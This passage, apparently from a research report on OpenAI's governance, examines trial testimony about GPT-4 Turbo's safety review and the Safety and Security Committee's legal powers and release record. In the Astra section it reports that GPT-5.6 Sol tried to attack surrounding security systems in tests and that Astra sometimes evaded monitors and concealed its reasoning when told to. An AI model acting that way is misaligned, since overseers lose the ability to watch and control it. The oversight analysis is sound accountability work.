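Murati is nevertheless a strong witness because she testified under oath about events in which she took part. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but her testimony did not always favour Musk's side. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify removing him. She also described her criticism as entirely about management. She said the model was eventually reviewed, a detail that someone inventing a story to damage Altman would probably have left out.

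### One witness behind several accounts

The same complaint appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Tasha McCauley, who received the memo as a director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo. Three senior people might therefore seem to have caught Altman in the same falsehood.

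Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 rules that out. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirms that every screenshot in the section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether Kwon's discussions with Altman had disturbed him, Sutskever replied that he had the information from Murati and believed it. McCauley probably relied on the memo, Murati, or both. Hagey's account is not clearly independent either, since Mowshowitz suspects that Murati was one of her main sources.

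The screenshots could be better evidence than anyone's recollection if they include messages that Altman and Kwon wrote at the time, because a reader could then compare the two men's words directly. If they show only Murati describing the conversations to someone else, they confirm that she made the complaint in 2023 but add little about whether it was correct.

Sutskever testified that he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, but now realised that he had not known. He said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters, though he had learned no new facts that changed his view of what happened. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which might have made him more generous to it. But his admission concerns how little he had checked, and it is consistent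 with the rest of his testimony.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed

Murati's statement that she put the model through the DSB conflicts with what the jury heard the next day, when David Schizer testified. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards are supposed to work. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

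Molo asked Schizer, who had not witnessed the release, to assume a set of facts and give an opinion on them, so his opinion depends on those facts being true. His testimony is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review, and Molo's assumption that it did contradicted the sworn account of the only witness known to have handled the matter. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. Such fees are common for expert witnesses and are no reason to dismiss his view of directors' duties.

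Mowshowitz also writes of a "decision not to go through the safety board", which he considers defensible in itself. He may be describing what Altman proposed before Murati intervened. His account is a commentator's summary of a newspaper article and cannot outweigh Murati's testimony.

Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggested the opposite. She asked whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Sutskever did not know. A lawyer might ask such questions because the client can show that the review took place, or only to expose the limits of the witness's knowledge. The questions suggest what OpenAI's defence might have been but, like Molo's assumption, they are not evidence.

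Murati's account is therefore the best available, and the model probably went to the DSB. The timing and result are uncertain, because Peters reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board but gives no date or terms for any approval. If OpenAI gave customers access first and obtained approval later, Molo would be partly right, and the release would be a bypass, provided the DSB's rules covered it. If approval came first, the system worked, though only because Murati did not take Altman's word. As with the India test, no dated record from the DSB appears to be public.

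It is also reasonable to argue that the model needed no review. If the undisclosed threshold for review covered only substantial increases in ability, and not every new version, the companies could have considered the model a cheaper version of one the DSB had already examined. Altman could have made this argument to Murati openly. Attributing the conclusion to the lawyers made it harder to dispute, because a technology chief can challenge a colleague's opinion of a model's abilities but will usually defer to counsel on what a contract or policy requires.

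### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo opened the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman first replied that he believed so and then, according to Quartz (2026), changed his answer to an unqualified yes. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that when Molo said people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification for it.

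These general denials do not cover what Altman told the directors about the three enhancements or what Kwon told him about GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's main response to the lawsuit was that Musk wanted to harm a competitor. Musk's motives are a good reason to be wary of claims his lawyers made without evidence, such as the assumption they put to Schizer, but a weaker reason to doubt Murati, who complained about Altman's conduct in 2023, before Musk sued.

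The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without deciding any of this. After less than two hours of deliberation, a unanimous nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's finding was advisory and did not bind the court, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged wrongdoing. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

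A verdict on the merits might not have resolved the disputes over the DSB either. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and the jury could have decided those claims without determining whether GPT-4 Turbo went through a particular review. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described Musk's lawyers as using the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, which did not require proving that a release broke a rule. The verdict therefore leaves open whether Altman misled his colleagues about the DSB, and the trial's main contribution was to put Murati's account under oath.

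### Checking an approval at its source

Toner and Murati each discovered a problem by checking Altman's claims. Toner looked at what the DSB had approved, and Murati asked the lawyer whose opinion Altman had cited. If either had taken his word, the DSB could have kept its formal powers and still given no protection, because the people relying on it would have been wrong about what it had decided or whether it needed to decide. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. A review process is supposed to reduce that dependence, but it can do so only if the directors can see the reviewers' decisions for themselves.

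Directors cannot repeat every safety review and have to trust some of their colleagues' reports, but checking whether an approval exists takes far less work than checking whether it was wise. The DSB could have sent the directors a dated list of its decisions, showing which model and features each one covered and any conditions attached. The list would have exposed the discrepancy over the three enhancements without Toner having to ask. It would have helped less with GPT-4 Turbo, since the DSB makes no decision about a model that never reaches it. To cover such cases, OpenAI would also have needed to record every exemption, the reason for it and who granted it.

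Such records can also protect a chief executive against a false accusation. The directors who voted to dismiss Altman had Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo, but Sutskever never asked Kwon whether the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and that the directors lacked experience. If the DSB's records or a written opinion from Kwon had supported Altman, the directors could have learned this before they voted.

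According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article, the directors felt unable to disclose that much of their information came from Murati, and they stayed largely silent about their reasons for the dismissal. Murati and other executives then gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or the executive team would quit. If the official approval records had supported Murati, the directors could have shown them to the staff to support at least one of their complaints without exposing her.

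Access to the records would not have made the directors willing to act on them. Altman remained chief executive for most of a year after Toner discovered that two of the three approvals were missing.

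## How the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are written

In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Altman, the company wrote the board's power over releases into a policy. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, management decided whether to release a model and the directors held "the right to reverse decisions", as quoted by Business Insider. The outlet called this a veto, and KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* gave the same impression. Both descriptions are fair in that nobody had authority over the board. But the directors could reverse a decision only after management had made it, and the quoted rule did not require Altman to tell them about a launch in advance.

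OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024, as it began training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of existing safety practices. It was led by four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. According to Carrier Management (2024), the members also included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of security, Matt Knight. Altman was helping to advise the board on decisions he would make as chief executive, alongside people who worked for him. That was reasonable for a review of the company's procedures, which staff knew best, but it was a poor design for a check on management.

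After the review ended, OpenAI announced on 16 September 2024 that the SSC would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the company's staff left the committee. Management would brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases and keep reporting on models after launch.

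The SSC also gained authority to delay a release, which it held "along with the full board". That phrase did not make clear whether the SSC could act alone or needed the other directors' support. The SSC would also approve a single safety framework that OpenAI planned to create, with defined criteria for launches. This was the only approval in the announcement, and it concerned the rules for launches rather than any particular launch.

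When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it left out the Safety and Security Committee's authority to delay a launch and mentioned only the board's power to reverse a decision.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The SSC's powers acquired legal weight because OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A charity controlled the business, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the change. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's mission identifies its beneficiaries as all of humanity.

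OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan in 2025 after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (MOU), dated 27 October 2025, lists OpenAI's detailed commitments, in return for which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the reorganisation. In the MOU, "NFP" means the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and "PBC" means the company. Five of its paragraphs define the SSC's position.

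Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily weigh stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule is part of the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and also covers what SSC members do on the committee. A director may not argue that a delay would cost too much revenue, but may still argue that it would let a less careful rival get ahead, because that is a claim about humanity's interests. Someone who wants to launch could make that argument sincerely. The paragraph binds directors, but the Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive, and it is less clear that Altman must disregard revenue when deciding as an executive.

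Under paragraph 9, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's directors gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024. The paragraph also commits the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC an approval right.

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and bars the chair from the company's. The chair, initially Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. Kolter also receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything more they are told about safety and security. This access would have helped with a problem like the three GPT-4 enhancements, where a document given to the board could have corrected Altman's account. It would not have helped with the India test, because Altman told the directors nothing about it. To find out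 about a test like that, the SSC would have to use its separate right to demand reports, and it would have to know what to ask about.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore block a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, perhaps because its members distrust the tests or see a danger the framework does not track. The words "along with the full board" no longer appear, so the SSC can evidently act alone.

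The last of the five, paragraph 24, sends disputes under the MOU to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### Approval or halt?

Paragraph 9 describes an approval right, and paragraph 11 describes a power to halt. Suppose OpenAI finishes testing a model on a Thursday, the results are below every threshold, and the SSC cannot meet until Monday. A Friday launch would be a breach of contract if paragraph 9 gives the SSC an approval right, but might not be if the SSC only has a power to halt.

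The two paragraphs are compatible, since a body that approves launches can also have the power to stop one later. Courts generally try to read a document so that every clause has an effect. Read that way, the MOU requires OpenAI to get the SSC's agreement before a launch and to obey if the SSC later orders it to stop. This is the most natural reading, but paragraph 9 is worded loosely enough to allow a weaker one.

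The contract is to provide "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". "Effective" might mean that the right must work in practice. It might also mean that the SSC has something that amounts to an approval right without being one, such as an ability to delay releases that management would be unwilling to defy. The reference to current practice doesn't settle this, because OpenAI had publicly described that practice as briefings and an authority to delay. If the SSC was already approving releases before October 2025, the company's 2024 announcement understated its role. Otherwise, a right "consistent with" its earlier practice may add little.

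The right also covers company actions relating to safety and security "as described above", and the text above describes the SSC's job of overseeing "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. A company lawyer could argue that the SSC approves the procedure for releasing models, as OpenAI had proposed in 2024, and not each release. The counterargument is that releasing a model is plainly an action relating to safety. That seems the better argument, although the contract may contain a definition that defeats it.

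Read broadly, paragraph 9 would cover much more than releases, because training a dangerous model and testing one inside the company are also actions relating to safety. A right to approve such actions would let the SSC intervene during training and internal testing, when a power over releases has no effect. Paragraph 11 is harder to read that broadly. "Mitigation measures" could include changes to how OpenAI trains or tests a model, but the only measure the paragraph names is halting a release.

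Kolter's own description is closer to a power to halt. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported days after the agreements that Kolter thought they largely confirmed authority the SSC already had. Kolter said the committee could do things like "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than the power in either paragraph because the recipient can refuse it. Kolter was giving a journalist an example, not interpreting a contract, but it is odd that the chair of a committee with a new approval right did not mention that right.

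Delaware's announcement also omits the approval right. The Delaware Department of Justice called the SSC "a critical decision maker" and described its power to halt releases in almost the same words as paragraph 11. The omission may only reflect the brevity of a press release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have followed the restructuring closely, cites both California's paragraph 9 and the seventh paragraph of Delaware's formal Statement of No Objection as sources of the approval right.

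OpenAI's staff have had a third text to follow, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates the reorganisation and mentions neither the approval right nor the power to halt. It could be consistent with the MOU if the chief executive decides for the company and the SSC then decides whether the company may proceed, but the framework includes no such second step. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that it was 17 months old and did not reflect the existence of two boards. The company was already rewriting it by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A new version does not seem to have appeared yet. When it does, the SSC's place in the release procedure will be good evidence of which power OpenAI thinks the SSC has.

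### The missing documents

OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing two documents. One is the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which should state what needs approval, when the company must ask and what happens if it doesn't. The company was supposed to give California a copy promptly, so the state probably has this information. The other is the written consent of September 2024, the resolution in which the directors set out the SSC's authority. Paragraph 9 quotes one clause of it after the word "including", which implies there are other clauses.

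The term "safety and security" also lacks a public definition, though it determines what the SSC may approve under paragraph 9 and when directors must disregard financial considerations under paragraph 8. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract has obvious safety implications, but a company could just as easily treat it as a sales matter.

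Kolter has given the broadest account of the term. He told O'Brien that the SSC was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. He mentioned agents that leak data after reading malicious text, theft of model weights, help with bioweapons, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for mental health effects. If Kolter's account is correct, the SSC could block a chatbot that is bad for its users even if it would not help a terrorist. An interview does not bind the company, though, and a later chair could take a narrower view.

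OpenAI can change some of these terms more easily than others. Neither party can end the MOU without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the text sets no notice period, whereas a change of control at the company requires 21 days' notice. Material amendments to the contract need only be provided promptly, which could mean after they are made. An amendment that removed the SSC's power to halt releases would contradict paragraph 11, which says the SSC "will continue to have" that power. An amendment that narrowed the meaning of "safety and security" would be harder for California to challenge.

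### Who sits on the committee

The SSC had four members from September 2024 until Paul Christiano joined as the fifth in September 2026. Inside Philanthropy confirmed in August 2026 that D'Angelo was still a member. Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of the nonprofit in September 2026, and there is no sign that either has left the committee.

| Member | Background | Role on OpenAI Group's board | Business tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
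|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Observer without a vote | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Director | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of US Cyber Command | Director | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony Corporation | Director | None |
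| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Observer without a vote | Joined after the list appeared |

Three of the five members are thus directors of the company they oversee. Critics objected to this overlap as soon as OpenAI announced the deal. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the SSC needed more independence to do its job. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful. He thought the deal gave the SSC a "pretty active role", but said much would depend on who its members were and their ties to OpenAI.

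The company did not answer CalMatters' questions about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the shared directors as a way to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards do hear about the company's problems as they arise, which would have helped the directors who learned of the India test by chance. Two boards that disagreed could also leave OpenAI unable to make decisions. But the SSC is useful only if it can disagree with the company, so the attorneys general were in effect asking for some fragmentation.

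Paragraph 8 is a better answer, because it bars D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman from considering stockholders' interests when they act for the SSC. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training, which is slightly awkward because the officer works for the company.

The SSC also has fewer ties to OpenAI's business than the rest of the board. Not For Private Gain found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the SSC. The others included David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who were appointed to both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

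### The second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI had promised both states that within a year of the reorganisation, by late October 2026, a second director would serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Not For Private Gain pointed out that ten months after the reorganisation, Kolter was still the only such director. The OpenAI Foundation then announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would be only a non-voting observer at the company.

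This plainly meets Delaware's version of the promise, which required at least two directors of the nonprofit who do not serve on the company's board. California's version, in paragraph 14, required "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only the nonprofit. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" refers to the date of signing, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, and OpenAI seems to have had this in mind when it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit alone. If "current" refers to the deadline, Christiano qualifies. California is unlikely to object, since the purpose was to have a second person free of duties to the company. But the nonprofit did this by adding a director, and every director who served on both boards still does.

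Christiano is hard to describe as captured by OpenAI. He led alignment research there until 2021 and later advised the US government's centre for testing frontier models. He still holds that government post, but recuses himself from its OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's practices by joining. He added that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Most of the SSC's work does not yet meet that standard, since its proceedings are confidential. Christiano is also one of five members, and nobody has published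 the SSC's voting rule.

### Time and staff

All five members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give grants and run its general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. A year earlier, the optimism of Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the report, had depended on staffing. He told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or could "just be the words on paper", and that Kolter's group would need to be able to hire.

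The coalition also cites Taylor's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That reading is a little harsh, because the question was about staff for safety research, which the nonprofit was never supposed to conduct. Still, one might have expected Taylor to mention the nonprofit's power over every OpenAI release.

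When Kolter's committee, the SSC, became independent, OpenAI promised it regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. The MOU also obliges the company to lend the nonprofit staff, models and research free of charge where the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the SSC can therefore have as many analysts as the nonprofit is willing to demand. But analysts on loan from the company would be checking the work of colleagues and of managers they may have to return to. Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally asked for two delays, so a lack of known staff has not kept it from acting.

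### Who can enforce the agreements

The MOU is between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. Neither the SSC nor the company is a separate party, and the MOU sets no penalty for a release that the SSC did not approve. To enforce it, the state would have to persuade a judge in San Francisco that OpenAI had broken a commitment, and then ask for a remedy. By contrast, a California statute allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework.

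The attorney general's office would have to learn of the breach before it could act. OpenAI agreed that the office would meet twice a year with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee and quarterly with senior people from the company. The agreement does not require meetings with the SSC, whose members would be the first to know if the company had ignored them.

The SSC's approval right is contained in a contract. If the company released a model without the SSC's agreement, the nonprofit would be the obvious claimant, and its board would decide whether to sue unless the contract provides otherwise. As of September 2026, nine of that board's eleven directors were also directors of the company.

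## Which OpenAI releases the committee reviewed, delayed or let through

The contract that gives the SSC its approval right is secret, so the committee's past decisions are the best guide to how much power it has, but most of these are also secret. OpenAI has acknowledged that the SSC reviewed o1, released in September 2024. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified to two formal requests for delay without naming the models. No known source documents OpenAI releasing a model over the committee's objection or without a review the committee was entitled to.

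### GPT-4o, before the committee existed

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about two weeks before it formed the SSC. The launch was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, according to a *Washington Post* article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

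A member of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, was less critical. The team did its evaluations in one week, which this person considered long enough, though "squeezed". The team had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the work, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

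The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let management keep the launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests. But it also shows that the team did not expect to move the date. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so an outside committee might well have agreed to the launch. It could still have insisted on a second week of testing, which nobody on the safety team seems to have been able to do.

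The SSC did not yet exist when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the release did not bypass it. The DSB was still supposed to approve launches above its threshold, but the *Post* did not mention the DSB.

### o1, the first release with a reported review

When OpenAI announced on 16 September 2024 that it was making the SSC independent, it also said the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said the full board had looked at the safety assessment too.

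The committee probably had no power to delay o1's first release. OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, on 12 September. The directors' written consent setting out the SSC's authority is dated 15 September, and the announcement came a day later. If the committee reviewed o1 before the launch, it probably did so in its original, purely advisory form, with Altman still a member, and a later review would have been too late to delay the release.

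OpenAI wrote that the committee had "reviewed" the results, but did not say when, what the outcome was, or whether the committee had approved the release. The announcement strongly suggests that directors were seeing test results by September 2024, which would have been an improvement on the India test, but it does little to show that the release depended on their agreement. The full version of o1, released that December when the independent committee was in place, would have been a fairer test of the committee's role.

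### Kolter's testimony

In late 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript of 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which had also delayed the model. He also said that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

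Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for *The Verge*, also reported the two formal requests, so the number does not depend on an advocacy group's selection from the transcript. Their headline was that the committee had "formally delayed" releases. Strictly speaking, Kolter described requests, but if nobody pushed back, OpenAI presumably did what the committee asked.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the SSC's power than the formal ones, because they suggest that it has something close to an approval right in practice. If the SSC could only halt releases, management could launch a model while the committee was still waiting for data. Kolter's account suggests that OpenAI waited, and the words "final review" suggest that the company treats the committee's review as a normal step before launch. Management may only have been waiting out of courtesy, though, and it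 would be least likely to do so when a competitor was about to launch.

Neither account of the testimony identifies the two models. They cannot include any version of Astra, because OpenAI first announced a delay to that model in August 2026, three months after Kolter testified. One plausible candidate is the open-weight model OpenAI planned to release in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman postponed it a week before the planned launch to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that "this one can't be deprecated". A company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an oversight committee would have had good reason to be careful with the release. But Altman attributed the delay to the team's need for more time and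 did not mention the SSC. OpenAI's staff could also have postponed the launch themselves, so matching this delay to Kolter's testimony would be a guess.

The committee's performance is hard to judge without knowing which models it delayed, when and why. A request to wait two days for a missing report and one to wait two months for better protection against bioweapons would each count as one formal delay. It is unclear whether the requests came before or after the agreements of October 2025 strengthened the committee's authority. Kolter, as quoted, also did not say whether OpenAI changed either model before releasing it. If OpenAI changed neither, the delays may have improved the committee's understanding without making the models safer.

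The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for things management was willing to give. What Kolter said is consistent with both explanations. By May 2026, the SSC had shown that it could delay a release, but not that it could stop one that management was determined to launch.

Kolter had some reason to present the committee as active, since he chairs it and was testifying in a case against OpenAI. But his claims were modest and specific, he was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to expose any exaggeration. His testimony is therefore the best evidence available about the SSC's work. Its main limitation is that he could speak only about models the committee knew of, so his count would have left out an undisclosed test like the one in India.

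The committee relies on evidence from OpenAI's safety staff. He said about 200 people there work on safety, in teams whose responsibilities include safeguards and testing, the Preparedness Framework, alignment and the rules for model behavior. The committee had four part-time members at the time. Asking for more data is probably the most useful thing such a small group can do, because it makes the company's much larger staff do the checking.

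### GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, a few months after it had promised California a contract giving the SSC an approval right. Altman said it was the first model to reach the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. The safeguards were meant to protect against the model deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had also broken the law.

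OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in its tests, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. However, it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

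OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable on safety grounds, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. The Midas Project doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This criticism is more damaging, because a company that waits until launch to interpret its rule already knows which interpretation will let it go ahead. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found the wording unambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

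None of this shows whether the SSC agreed to the release. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". That process may well have included the SSC, since OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief it on major releases, but the spokesperson mentioned only the Safety Advisory Group, whose members all work for the company.

The Midas Project alleged only that OpenAI breached its framework, which doesn't establish whether the SSC approved the release. The SSC could have studied the disputed wording and accepted management's interpretation, in which case the release had the committee's agreement even if a court later found that it broke SB 53. Alternatively, management could have been right about the safeguards but never taken the model to the committee. OpenAI would then have followed its framework but still bypassed the SSC, provided the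 contract requires approval of each release.

The SSC was well placed to resolve the ambiguity before the launch. OpenAI had planned since 2024 for the committee to approve the criteria for launches, and its members had less to gain from an early launch than the managers who interpreted the wording. If the committee did approve this interpretation, OpenAI could easily have defended itself by saying so, but it did not.

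In May 2026, three months after the dispute, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For instance, it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outsiders. SB 53's penalties now apply to the narrower document, so OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law. The SSC could still block a release that broke such a promise.

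### Astra, the first model rated Critical

In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because internal tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to put the right safeguards in place first. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards sufficient, having delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

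OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the Trump administration had also reviewed the model. That review was voluntary and took place under an unpublished framework that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

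OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for its decision. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. The company also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes new checks on internal deployment, including alignment tests a model has to pass before staff can use it widely.

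OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that the model had been instructed to do this, and that in other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

The SSC exists to consider questions such as whether that loss of monitoring was acceptable. The Preparedness Framework sets no risk threshold for such a loss, and the SSC can demand precautions beyond the framework's. But OpenAI's posts of 1 and 3 September do not mention the SSC. In them, OpenAI writes that "we" judged Astra safe enough, which could mean the chief executive, the staff, or everyone including the SSC.

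The committee would also have had little to check OpenAI's safeguards against. The framework listed no safeguards for Critical models, because the company had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its precautions instead. Weeks of testing are not pure improvisation, but without a written standard, a committee cannot tell management that a required safeguard is missing. It has to persuade management that the safeguard should be required, or use its power to halt the release.

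### GPT-6.1 Astra

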